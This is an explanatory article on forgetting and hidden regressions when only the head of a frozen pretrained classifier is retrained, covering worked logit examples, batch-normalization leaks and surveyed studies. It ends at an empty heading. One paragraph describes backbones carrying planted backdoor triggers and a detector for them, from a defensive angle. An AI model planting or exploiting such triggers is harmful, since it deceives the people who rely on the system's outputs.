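# Forgetting and hidden regressions when only the head of a pretrained model is retrained

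## Backbones, heads and what forgetting means

Last-layer retraining adapts a pretrained neural network to new data by changing only its final layer. The other layers, which usually hold well over 99% of the weights, stay unchanged. The method needs little compute and works with small datasets. The model's old behaviour can still get worse, even though so few of its weights change.

Suppose a hospital buys a classifier for chest X-rays and retrains the last layer on its own scans. It tests the old and new versions on the same 1,000 local scans, and accuracy rises from 88% to 91%. Ten of those scans show free air under the diaphragm, a rare sign that can mean a perforated bowel. The old version catches eight of the ten, and the new one catches four. The four extra misses lower overall accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, but better results on the other scans raise it by 3.4, so anyone who looks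 only at overall accuracy won't notice the extra misses.

### The parts of the model

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The backbone turns an input x, here a scan, into a feature vector f(x), which is a list of numbers (512 of them in ResNet-18, a common image network). The head turns the feature vector into predictions. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, note that developers often train the two in unison but that it helps to think of them as separate entities. The head is usually a single linear layer:

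logits = W f(x) + b

W holds one row of weights per class, and b holds one constant per class. The head computes a class's score, called its logit, by multiplying each feature by the matching weight in that class's row, summing the products and adding the class's constant. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. When one scan can have several labels, developers often replace softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each logit into a separate probability that the label applies.

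A toy example with two features and b = 0 shows how changing W alone can change a prediction. Suppose a scan with free air has the feature vector (3, 1), and the old rows of W are (0.5, 0.5) for "normal", (0, 1) for "pneumonia" and (1, 0) for "free air". The logits are 2, 1 and 3, and softmax gives free air a probability of about 67%. Retraining then changes the "normal" row to (0.9, 0.5) and the "free air" row to (0.8, 0). The feature vector is still (3, 1), but the logits are now 3.2, 1 and 2.4, and the model classifies the scan as normal with a probability of about 64%.

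### What each training method changes

Last-layer retraining changes W and b and leaves f fixed. With 512 features and ten classes, W and b contain 5,130 of the network's roughly 11 million parameters. Researchers call the same procedure linear probing when the head is new and the aim is to find out how good the features are.

Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights, so both the feature vectors and the way the head combines them can change. Its advantage is better performance on the new task. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) explains that a head on frozen features typically does worse on that task because the backbone doesn't represent some of the information the task needs.

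LoRA (low-rank adaptation) falls between full fine-tuning and head-only training. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so a weight matrix M becomes M + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. In the language model BERT-base, a 768 by 768 attention matrix has 589,824 entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 12,288 in total. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) uses that rank on two of the matrices in each attention layer and describes LoRA as a frozen-backbone method. That description is accurate for the stored weights but not for the features f(x), which change because the added matrices work inside the backbone. Results for LoRA therefore do not carry over directly to a model in which only the head trains.

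### Ways to attach the head

"Retraining the head" covers several different operations, and what a model can lose depends on which of them the developer chose.

The mildest option is to store the old head and add a new one beside it. The hospital would keep the vendor's W and b for the vendor's labels and fit a second pair for its own. With a frozen backbone, the old head receives the same feature vectors as before and returns the same logits, so nothing is forgotten. However, someone has to know which head to use for each input. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with handwritten digits that a model learns two at a time. If the user specifies which pair an image belongs to, the model only has to choose between two digits, such as 8 and 9. Otherwise it must choose among all ten, which is much harder. Storing the old head also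 doesn't prevent forgetting if the backbone changes. In the version of fine-tuning that Li and Hoiem describe, the old head stays fixed while the backbone adapts to the new task, and performance on the old task drops because the old head isn't adjusted to the changed features.

A second option, which the invented hospital used, is to keep training the old head on local data. The list of labels stays the same, but training can change every row of W, including the row of an absent class (one the model already had but that does not occur in the local data). The earlier values are lost unless somebody saved a copy.

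Developers can also add new classes to an existing head. In *Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification*, Casciotti and Mesaros (2026) started with a network for 30 kinds of sound and added five more at each of four further steps, without reusing the earlier recordings. In one set-up, they froze the backbone after the first step and trained only the growing head. When a classifier must pick one class, such as a single diagnosis in a hospital, enlarging the head can change its old behaviour even if the old rows stay the same, because a new class's logit may be the highest. Casciotti and Mesaros's network avoids this particular problem because a recording can have several labels and each class has its own sigmoid.

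Finally, the developer can discard the old head and train a new one from random weights, using only the local data. If the hospital wants different labels from the vendor's, losing the old ones is intentional. But if the new head is meant to predict the same labels, everything the old W learned from a larger and more varied collection of scans is lost, and the new head has only a few examples from which to relearn any class that is rare in the local data.

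Research on continual learning, which studies models trained on one task after another, groups its problems in a similar way. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) distinguishes task-incremental learning, in which the model is told which task it faces and can use a separate head for each, from domain-incremental and class-incremental learning. In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay the same but the inputs change, as when a classifier moves to a new hospital. In class-incremental learning, the list of classes grows and the model must choose among all of them. These categories correspond only loosely to head designs, and *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) stresses that the layout of the output layer is separate from the conditions of the test.

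### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought catastrophic forgetting to wide notice in 1989 with a network that learned addition. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment. The network first trained on the 17 single-digit additions that include a 1 until it got all of them right. It then trained on the 17 that include a 2. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its score on the first set had dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds the score was 1%, and by round 15 the network got none of the first set right. Even 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets, went wrong early in the second phase. McCloskey and Cohen tried several remedies, including freezing some of the connections, but none worked well enough.

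Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested networks on standard memory tasks in which items arrive one after another. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to distinguish studied items from unfamiliar ones also did not improve steadily with more learning, and in some cases it got worse.

French attributes forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalize. The networks were small, with no large pretrained backbone, and their internal layers kept training. Experiments on them showed that new training can wipe out old performance, but not how much of that damage remains when the features are fixed.

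### Measuring forgetting

Write a(k, i) for the accuracy on task i after the model has trained on tasks 1 to k. With T tasks in all, the forgetting of task i is

F(i) = a(i, i) − a(T, i)

that is, the accuracy just after the model learned the task minus the accuracy at the end. Chaudhry and colleagues give an example with four tasks, in which accuracy on the first runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 as training proceeds. Forgetting is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. They themselves prefer to subtract from the best accuracy so far, which gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and so registers that the second task had helped the first before later ones hurt it. The two versions can disagree about the same model, so a reader comparing published figures needs to check which one the researchers used. A negative result under the first formula means that later training improved the old task.

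The formula works for a single label as well as for a whole task. For all 1,000 of the hospital's scans, it gives 0.88 − 0.91 = −0.03, an improvement after the update. For the free air label alone, it gives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

### Lost information and unused information

Accuracy on an old task can fall for two reasons. The feature vectors may no longer contain the information the task needs, or they may still contain it but the head no longer uses it. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the second. If the features are reordered and the head is left unchanged, every weight multiplies the wrong feature and accuracy collapses, even though the feature vectors still contain all the same values.

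Researchers tell the two apart by freezing the backbone, fitting a fresh head to data from the old task and measuring how much accuracy returns. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) call the accuracy drop in the model's own output shallow forgetting and the drop that remains with a fresh head deep forgetting. French describes an earlier form of this idea, the "savings" test, in which researchers timed how long a network took to relearn what it seemed to have forgotten. Networks often relearned very quickly, though later work found cases in which they did not.

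In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained all layers of a ResNet-18 on ten image tasks in a row, with ten classes in each. Accuracy on the first task fell from 0.548 to 0.000. Training a new head on the final, frozen backbone brought it back to 0.415, about three quarters of the original. Guessing among the first task's ten classes would score 0.1, so a score of zero suggests that classes from later tasks were outscoring the old ones every time. A second linear classifier on features from the end of the same network reached 0.468, so the recoverable share is approximate and depends partly on how one fits the classifier.

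Trivedi and Melwani conclude that forgetting is mainly a failure of access. Hess and colleagues are more sceptical and raise a good objection. A fresh head's success shows that the backbone holds useful information now, but that information may come from features learned on other tasks, with the old task's features lost. They tested this by training a second network on the same sequence of tasks with one left out. By the end, fresh heads did almost as well on the omitted task with this network as with the one that had trained on it. They also measured forgetting as a share of what the features had gained during each task. By that measure, forgetting was about as severe in the features as in the output, except on the first few tasks.

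The two losses can also happen at very different speeds. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small language models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned all their weights on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but their internal representations of deleted and kept rules began to separate only after orders of magnitude more training steps. Luo and colleagues explain the fast phase with a linear model on fixed features, which is very close to a head on a frozen backbone.

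The objection from Hess and colleagues doesn't apply when only the head is retrained. The features of every old case are the same before and after, so they still hold whatever information they held, and all of the forgetting is of the unused kind. To use that information again, a hospital needs a copy of the old head or a set of old scans.

### Regressions and hidden regressions

The term "forgetting" applies to a task or a class. Software engineers use a broader term, "regression", for anything that worked before an update and works less well after it. In a classifier, a regression is a case or group of cases that the new model handles worse than the old one. The group may be a whole class, such as free air, or part of one, such as free air on scans from a portable machine. A regression is hidden when the reported average score does not show it.

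Averages hide regressions because gains elsewhere cancel them and because rare cases carry little weight. At the hospital, correct answers rose from 880 to 910 overall but fell from 8 to 4 on scans with free air. With these figures, anywhere from 4 to 90 scans could have gone from right to wrong (negative flips).

Average forgetting scores can mislead in the same way. In Pandey's main experiment, BERT-base learned four language tasks in sequence with LoRA, and forgetting averaged 0.6% over the first three. The model lost 3.3 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but a slight gain on a grammar task partly offset this loss in the average. When Pandey extended the sequence to six tasks, average forgetting stayed low compared with full fine-tuning, but the model lost a great deal on one task, recognizing paraphrases.

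## What a frozen backbone keeps and where freezing leaks

If the backbone is frozen and nothing before the head changes, every input x produces the same feature vector f(x) as before. Putting the old W and b back therefore restores the old model exactly, including its behavior on kinds of scan that nobody thought to test.

Keeping the old head takes little storage, about 20 kilobytes for its 5,130 parameters in the ten-class example. To undo full fine-tuning, the hospital would need a copy of the whole ResNet-18, which is about 45 megabytes. It would also have to run two complete networks to compare old and new predictions, whereas two heads on a frozen backbone can use the same feature vector.

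However, somebody has to decide which inputs go to the old head. A rule based on the scanner or the ward works if that information comes with the scan. The invented hospital has a harder problem, because its new head is worse on scans with free air, and nobody knows which scans show free air before reading them. The hospital could run both heads and have a radiologist check the scan whenever their predictions differ, but this takes the radiologist's time. If each label has its own sigmoid, it could also take the free air prediction from the old head and the others from the new one. Combining predictions this way is riskier with softmax, because logits from heads trained differently may not be on the same scale.

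### Faults that stay in the features

Freezing also preserves a backbone's faults. A common one is reliance on a spurious feature, which correlates with a label in the training data but does not determine it. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues planted such a feature by adding a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, and trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset. They then replaced the head and trained only the new one on other image collections, none of which contained the square. When they added the square to test images that the new model had classified correctly, it consistently got more of them wrong, across the collections they tried, than a model whose backbone was trained without the square.

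Balancing the new training data did not fully solve the problem for head-only training. Salman and colleagues spread yellow squares evenly across the classes in the new data, so that the square no longer predicted the class. The model was still sensitive to the square after head-only training on this data, but full fine-tuning on the same data removed that sensitivity.

Salman and colleagues found the same pattern with more natural features. They trained a backbone to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 photographs in which 80% of the old faces were men's and 80% of the young faces were women's. They then retrained the head on women only, with equal numbers of old and young. The model still tended to classify men as old, and adding men to the new data, balanced by age, did not remove this bias. Even an ordinary ImageNet backbone, with no deliberately added bias, passed on a similar one.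 ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, does not. When the researchers laid a chain-like pattern over CIFAR-10 images, the predictions of models with the ImageNet backbone shifted heavily towards one class. Models trained only on CIFAR-10 were not affected.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic that the choice of local data can correct inherited bias, but they trained all the layers. In one test, they fine-tuned a pretrained network on 1,024 photographs to detect bags under the eyes. When women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in those photographs, the network's false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points without reducing overall performance. At 40% the gap was 5 points,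 and performance fell slightly. Wang and Russakovsky think freezing layers led Salman and colleagues to a different conclusion. That fits Salman and colleagues' comparison, in which the same balanced data was enough with full fine-tuning but not when only the head was trained.

An inherited fault is not a regression if the old model made the same mistakes. It can become one when the old head gave a spurious feature little weight and the new head gives it more. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) measured a case of this in *BiasFlow*. They trained ResNet-18 networks to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men are rare, and recorded worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among blond men, blond women, other men and other women. One network, trained with a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss, reached 86.3%. They then froze its backbone and trained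 a fresh head on the original, unbalanced data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, barely better than the 40.0% they got when they did the same with an uncorrected backbone.

A developer who downloaded the corrected model and retrained its head in the usual way could therefore lose almost all of the correction. This was possible because the features still contained information about gender, which a separate linear classifier could predict from them with 92.5% accuracy. The features also contained the information needed to detect blond hair, since fresh heads trained on balanced data reached roughly 79% to 84% across the backbones in the study. Deng and colleagues warn that the fall from 86.3% may partly reflect differences in how the two heads were trained, so it does not prove that the fresh head relied on gender. They also tried training the backbone with a penalty that pulls together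 the average features of men and women with the same hair label, and a fresh head trained on unbalanced data then reached 64.1%.

Medical backbones have similar faults. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images and their captions. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every test scan from one source correctly, but on scans from the other source it wrongly flagged 40% of those without COVID-19, about 10 out of 25. Kauffmann and colleagues found that text printed on the scans led the backbone to represent pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar. In pathology, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten pretrained models and found that their features identified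 the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. Classifiers trained on these features tended to confuse images of different cancers from the same centre.

An attacker can also deliberately plant a backdoor, which ties a trigger, such as a small pattern, to an output the attacker wants. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *BackdoorIDS* that a backbone with a backdoor behaves normally on clean images, and that the backdoor carries over to systems built on it. A good score on local scans is therefore no evidence that a backbone is safe. Many defences need the original pretraining data, which a hospital that buys or downloads a backbone won't have. Their detector needs only the backbone and the incoming image. It hides more and more of the image and checks whether the feature vector changes suddenly, as it does when the trigger stops working. They also observed that an active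 trigger leaves the rest of the image with almost no influence on the feature vector. If the yellow square had a similar effect, the retrained heads would have received little information about the rest of the image, which would help explain why balanced data did not fix them.

### The limits of a linear head

If two scans have the same feature vector, W f(x) + b is the same for both, whatever W and b are. Free air under the diaphragm can look like a loop of bowel lying between the liver and the diaphragm. Suppose the vendor's backbone turns both kinds of scan into the vector (3, 1). Every head will then flag both or neither, however large it is and however many local scans it is trained on.

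Vectors that are close but not identical cause a milder form of the problem. The logits of two scans differ by W(f(x₁) − f(x₂)), so when the vectors are close, the head needs large weights to separate the scans. Those weights also magnify any irrelevant variation in the same direction.

Some distinctions are out of reach for a linear head even though the features contain the information. Take two features that are each either 0 or 1, and suppose a finding is present when exactly one of them is 1. For any linear score s,

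s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(1, 0) + s(0, 1)

because each side adds up the same weights and constants. The score would have to be positive for both cases on the right and negative for both on the left, which is impossible. A head with an extra layer could solve this task.

These limits can make pretrained features worse than no pretraining at all, which researchers call negative transfer. Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, propose training a small second encoder beside the frozen backbone. The model becomes

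g(x) = v·f(x) + u·h(x)

where f is the frozen backbone, h is the new encoder, and v and u are the head's weights on their outputs. Only v, u and h train. If the frozen features suit the task, h has little to add. If they don't, h can learn the task from the local data more or less by itself.

The table gives percent accuracy for five of the dataset pairs that Xu and colleagues tested. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, STL is another set of photographs, and USPS and MNIST contain handwritten digits. The last row is for classifying product reviews as positive or negative.

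| Pretraining data → local data | Trained from scratch | Head only, frozen backbone | Frozen backbone plus new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 56.58 | 38.93 | 54.40 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 18.32 | 7.01 | 18.59 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL | 48.69 | 50.27 | 53.42 |
| USPS → MNIST | 62.07 | 67.00 | 70.05 |
| Books → kitchen goods | 71.66 | 66.74 | 72.72 |

In the first row, retraining only the head lowered overall accuracy by almost 18 points compared with training from scratch. Accuracy on the weakest class fell even more, from 37.20% to 16.94%. The new encoder recovered most of both losses, reaching 54.40% overall and 33.62% on the weakest class. All these scores are low for CIFAR-10, on which well-trained networks exceed 90%, so the experiment shows that negative transfer can happen but not how often it does with today's large backbones.

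Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for predicting a number with squared error. With n local examples and p frozen features, the expected excess error is at most of the order of

ρ^(2d/(2β+d)) · n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + p/n

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of input variables, β measures how smooth the true function is, and ρ measures how much of that function is left over after the best linear head on the frozen features. For d = 4 and β = 2, the first term is simply ρ/√n. Frozen features that halve the leftover therefore help that term as much as four times as many local examples would. With useless features, ρ is large, but the error still shrinks with n at the same rate as it would for a model trained from scratch. The guarantee concerns rates and not individual datasets, which is why training from scratch can still win by two points in the first row.

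The new encoder h protects performance on the new task but does not prevent forgetting, because h learned only from local data and the term u·h(x) is also added to the logits of old cases. The backbone f stays frozen, so the developer can still recover the old model by dropping that term and restoring the old head.

### Batch normalization

So far, we have assumed that nothing before the head changes. Freezing the weights does not always ensure this, mainly because of batch normalization, which ResNet-18 and many other image networks use to keep their internal values on a steady scale. For each channel (one of the parallel maps of values inside the network), a batch normalization layer subtracts that channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift.

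In training mode, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images, so a scan's features depend partly on which other scans are in the batch. The layer also keeps running averages of the mean and variance, which it uses later in evaluation mode. After each training batch, it updates the stored mean like this:

new stored mean = (1 − m) × old stored mean + m × batch mean

The number m is called the momentum, and its default in PyTorch is 0.1. The running averages are not weights and have no gradients, so freezing the weights does not stop the updates.

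Suppose the stored mean of a channel is 0, but the hospital's scanner produces brighter images, for which the mean is 2. The stored mean rises to 0.2 after one batch, 0.38 after two, and 2 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 1.3, after ten. If the standard deviation stays at 1, the layer then outputs values about 1.3 lower than before for the same scan.

The effect on the old head can be large. In the earlier toy example, a scan with free air had the feature vector (3, 1). If the shift reached the first feature unchanged, the vector would become (1.7, 1). The old head would then give logits of 1.35 for normal, 1 for pneumonia and 1.7 for free air, lowering the probability of free air from about 67% to 45%. Putting the old head back does not restore the old prediction, even though no weight in the network has changed.

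This leak is easy to introduce. PyTorch's *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (Chilamkurthy, 2017) shows how to use ResNet-18 as a fixed feature extractor for telling ants from bees. The code switches off gradients for the whole backbone but puts the entire model into training mode at the start of every pass through the data. With about 240 training images, batches of four and 25 passes, the batch normalization running averages go through roughly 1,500 updates, which erase almost all of the original values. This does no obvious harm in the tutorial, where the new head reaches 94.8% on the validation images, but the original ImageNet head would no longer receive the features it was trained on. Salman and colleagues' head-only experiments also froze the weights but not the batch normalization statistics, so their features were not strictly fixed, although the planted bias survived.

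In PyTorch, the fix is to put the backbone back into evaluation mode after every call that puts the whole model into training mode. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* warns that people sometimes confuse evaluation mode with switching off gradients, but the two settings are independent. A frozen backbone with batch normalization needs to be in evaluation mode and have its gradients switched off. Developers can also run the backbone once in evaluation mode, save the feature vectors and train the head on those. This is faster, but the head can't learn from randomly cropped or flipped copies of the images unless they save features for those too.

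In the Keras library, by contrast, setting a batch normalization layer's "trainable" option to false now also makes the layer use its stored averages and stop updating them. Before version 2.1.3, frozen layers kept updating their statistics, as Datumbox's *The Batch Normalization layer of Keras is broken* describes, so older code may behave differently. The example in Keras' *transfer learning* guide also runs the backbone explicitly in inference mode, which keeps the averages fixed if the developer later unfreezes some of the weights. Most language models and vision transformers avoid the problem because they use layer normalization, which computes its statistics from each input separately and stores none.

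### Dropout, preprocessing and precision

Dropout is less dangerous because it stores nothing. In training mode, it sets a random share of the values inside the network to zero and scales up the rest, so the same scan gives slightly different features each time. The old features return as soon as the developer switches to evaluation mode. But if a hospital uses the model with the backbone still in training mode, the same scan can get different predictions on different days.

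A change in preprocessing can alter the features even when the backbone is frozen. Kauffmann and colleagues showed this with PatchCore, a system that finds faulty products by comparing features from a fixed pretrained network with stored features of good ones. They replaced the method for shrinking images with a better one that smooths out jagged edges. PatchCore's average F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 because the new features no longer matched the stored ones. An old head faces the same risk if a retraining project also updates the image-processing library. Random crops and flips during training don't cause this problem, as long as the preprocessing for evaluation stays the same.

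Numerical precision usually matters least. Changing the processor or batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, which alters the last few digits. Storing values in 16 bits to save memory has a larger effect. In the common bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart, so logits of 3.201 and 3.204 become equal and the prediction depends on how the software breaks ties. Predictions are likely to flip this way only when the top two classes were already nearly tied.

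### Checking that the features are unchanged

A simple test catches all of these leaks. Before training, the developer chooses a fixed set of raw files, perhaps 200 scans, including some from classes that are absent from the local data. The old model processes them in evaluation mode, and the developer saves the feature vectors and logits. After training, the same files go through the complete new system, starting with the code that loads and resizes them. The developer then computes

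D = max |f_new(xᵢ)ⱼ − f_old(xᵢ)ⱼ|

the largest change in any feature j of any scan i. D should be zero or close to it. To find out how close, the developer can run the old model twice, once on each machine if the hardware has changed, and see how far the two runs differ. In the batch normalization example, D would be 1.3. As a last step, attaching the old head should reproduce the saved logits to within the same margin.

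If D is too large, the next step is to compare all the values stored in the two backbones, including the batch normalization running averages, which a comparison of the weights alone would miss. If all the values match, the likely causes are a backbone left in training mode, different preprocessing or different precision.

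## How training a head on local data changes old predictions

With a frozen backbone, retraining can change an old prediction only through W and b. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) worked out how far training on new cases moves the logits of old ones. In their frozen feature model, a network trains normally on one task, and then only its last layer trains on a second. They used this model to approximate networks that keep training every layer, having found that most forgetting in those networks comes from the later layers. A hospital that retrains only the head does keep the features fixed, so in its case treating them as fixed is not an approximation.

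### One training step

Leave out the constants b for the moment, and write w_c for the row of W that belongs to class c. The logit of class c for an old case x is

z_c(x) = w_c · f(x)

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products.

Training adjusts W to lower a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For a local case x′, the loss gradient g_c(x′) is the rate at which the loss rises when the logit of class c rises. With softmax and cross-entropy it is

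g_c(x′) = p_c(x′) − y_c(x′)

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient is negative for the correct class, because raising that logit lowers the loss, and positive for every other class.

A small increase in one weight of w_c raises the logit by that increase times the value of the matching feature. The gradient for the whole row is therefore g_c(x′) f(x′), and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

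new w_c = old w_c − η Σ g_c(x′) f(x′)

where the sum runs over the local cases in the batch. Taking the dot product of both sides with f(x) gives the change in the old case's logit:

Δz_c(x) = −η Σ [f(x)·f(x′)] g_c(x′)

The number in square brackets is the feature overlap between the old case and a local one. Each local case shifts the old case's logits in the direction that lowers the loss on the local case, and a larger overlap makes the shift larger. Since the features are frozen, the overlaps stay the same throughout training and only the gradients change.

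Take a head with three classes, A, B and C, and an old case of class C with features (1, 0.5). Its logits are 1.0 for A, 0 for B and 1.5 for C, so the old model gets it right. The hospital now trains on one local case of class A, with features (0.8, 0.6), to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The overlap is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1. With a learning rate of 1, which is large but keeps the arithmetic simple, the step looks like this:

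| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old case, logits before | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| Loss gradient at the local case | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Change in the old case's logits (−1.1 × gradient) | +0.55 | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| Old case, logits after | 1.55 | −0.33 | 1.28 |

The prediction changes from C to A. The model gave C a probability of 55% before the step and gives A 52% after it. It had already classified the local case correctly, so a test on local data would have shown a more confident answer but no change in accuracy.

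A second step on the same local case shifts the old case's logits less, by +0.35 for A and −0.15 for C, because the model now gives the local case a 68% probability of A and the gradients are smaller. Both shifts are still in the wrong direction for the old case.

The formula holds for plain gradient descent. With momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, the rows still move only along the feature vectors of local cases. Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, can move them in other directions, so a small overlap protects old predictions less. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, also shrinks the logits of old cases that have no overlap with the local data. Without b, it shrinks all of such a case's logits by the same factor, so the model becomes less confident but its prediction doesn't change.

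### Why intermediate similarity is worst

If an old case's feature vector is orthogonal to those of all the local cases, every overlap is zero and the old case's logits do not change, however long the head trains. For old cases with partial overlap, Ramasesh and colleagues show that one training step changes the logits by at most the learning rate times the length of the overlap vector times the length of the loss-gradient vector.

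One experiment used a small fully connected network that had first learned to tell cars from planes. It froze the network's features, trained the head on cats and horses, and rotated the second task's features further and further away from those of the first. Forgetting was lowest when the rotation was large. With fully orthogonal features, the predictions for cars and planes did not change at all, even though the head's weights changed a great deal. The distance between old and new weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a head has forgotten.

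Real features are rarely orthogonal. In ResNet-18 and many similar networks, the last step before the head averages non-negative values, so two cases have orthogonal feature vectors only if no feature is active in both.

A large overlap does harm when the backbone gives similar features to cases that need different answers. If the second task has the same data as the first, the overlaps are as large as they can be, but the gradients still push towards the same answers, so training just continues where it left off. In the worked example, a local case of class C with the same features (0.8, 0.6) would have raised the old case's logit for C and made its prediction safer.

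Forgetting therefore peaks somewhere between identical and unrelated tasks. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this in networks with all layers training. They made a series of second tasks by blending images and labels from the first task with those of a dissimilar one, and the networks forgot most at intermediate blends. They also trained a network to recognize six broad categories of CIFAR-100 photographs, three of animals and three of objects. They then continued training with different species in two of the animal categories, replacing foxes and porcupines with possums and raccoons, and hamsters and mice with shrews and squirrels. Of the four categories whose images had not changed, the network forgot the remaining animal category, large carnivores, the most.

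Forgetting depends on how similar the old and new data are in the backbone's features, which in turn depends on what the backbone has learned to distinguish. A network trained only to distinguish animals forgot more when the second task was about vehicles than when it was about other animals. A network trained on animals and vehicles together forgot more when the second task was about other animals, probably because it had learned to represent animals and vehicles differently. A hospital can't judge the risk from the names of the findings, but it can compute the overlaps in features if it has a few old cases.

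### What a trainable bias adds

Most heads also train the constants b, which machine-learning researchers call biases. A bias acts like the weight of one more feature that equals 1 for every input, so it adds 1 × 1 to every overlap:

Δz_c(x) = −η Σ [f(x)·f(x′) + 1] g_c(x′)

If the head has a bias, training it on a local case also changes the logits of old cases whose features are orthogonal to that case. In the example, an old case with features (0.6, −0.8) is orthogonal to the local case, since 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Its logits would not change without a bias, but with one they change by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. Every other input gets the same shift, in addition to any change from its overlap with the local case.

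Lesort, George and Rish (2022), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained only the output layer on frozen pretrained backbones over a series of image tasks, and found that removing the biases brought no improvement. This may be because the bias adds only 1 to the overlap in the formula, which is typically around 512 if 512 features each have a value of around 1.

The features can also act like a bias. Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023) found in *Learn or Recall?* that a language model's feature vectors lie in a narrow cone, so they all point in roughly the same direction. The feature vectors of any two inputs therefore overlap heavily, and a training step on one input moves the logits of all the others in much the same way.

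### Why absent classes lose ground

Suppose class C is absent from the local data. Then y_C is 0 for every local case, and the gradient for C is simply p_C(x′), which softmax always keeps above zero. Each step changes the row of C to

new w_C = old w_C − η Σ p_C(x′) f(x′)

Only examples of class C could push the weight row for C the other way, and the local data contains none. When features cannot be negative, every step lowers the logit of C or leaves it unchanged for every input, including genuine cases of C. The updates get smaller as p_C shrinks on the local data, but they never quite stop, so longer training does more damage.

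Because the probabilities at a local case add up to one, its gradients across all classes add up to zero. The local classes therefore gain, in total, what the absent classes lose. In the worked example, A gained the 0.55 that B and C together lost.

Training lowers the scores of some absent classes more than others. The size of the drop depends on p_C(x′), so it is largest for a class to which the old model often gives some probability in local cases. Free air is therefore at risk if the hospital's scans contain many bowel loops that look a little like it.

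Sigmoid heads have the same problem if the absent label is recorded as negative. When a hospital's label file has a zero for free air on every scan, the gradient for that label is the sigmoid's probability, which is again always positive. A rare class is affected somewhat less than an absent one, because its few cases push its logit up. If b is trained until the loss stops falling, and nothing else such as weight decay interferes, the average predicted probability of each class on the local training data equals that class's share of those data, which is zero for an absent class.

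When classes arrive a few at a time, the result is a bias towards recent ones. The classes in the latest batch of training data have just gained, and the earlier ones have been losing ever since their own data stopped. Lesort and colleagues show the effect in the head itself after training on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time. The last two classes ended with visibly longer rows and larger biases than the rest. Length matters because a logit can also be written as

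z_c(x) = |w_c| |f(x)| cos θ + b_c

where the bars stand for the length of a vector and θ is the angle between the row and the feature vector. A class with a long row or a large bias can win even when its row points in a less suitable direction than the correct class's.

Lesort and colleagues separate two ways in which a head on fixed features can forget an old class. In weight modification, training changes the old class's own row. In interference, that row stays the same, but another class's row comes to score higher on the old cases. In the worked example, C lost 0.22 through weight modification and A gained 0.55, which is interference. Either can flip a prediction, and remedies for one often have no effect on the other.

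Together, these effects can greatly reduce accuracy even when the features are good. In *Detachedly Learn a Classifier for Class-Incremental Learning*, Li, Jie and Deng (2023) trained a head on top of a frozen vision transformer, using CIFAR-100 in ten stages of ten classes each. The final accuracy over all classes was 25.0%, compared with 81.5% for a head trained on all the classes together.

### What breaks when half the classes are absent

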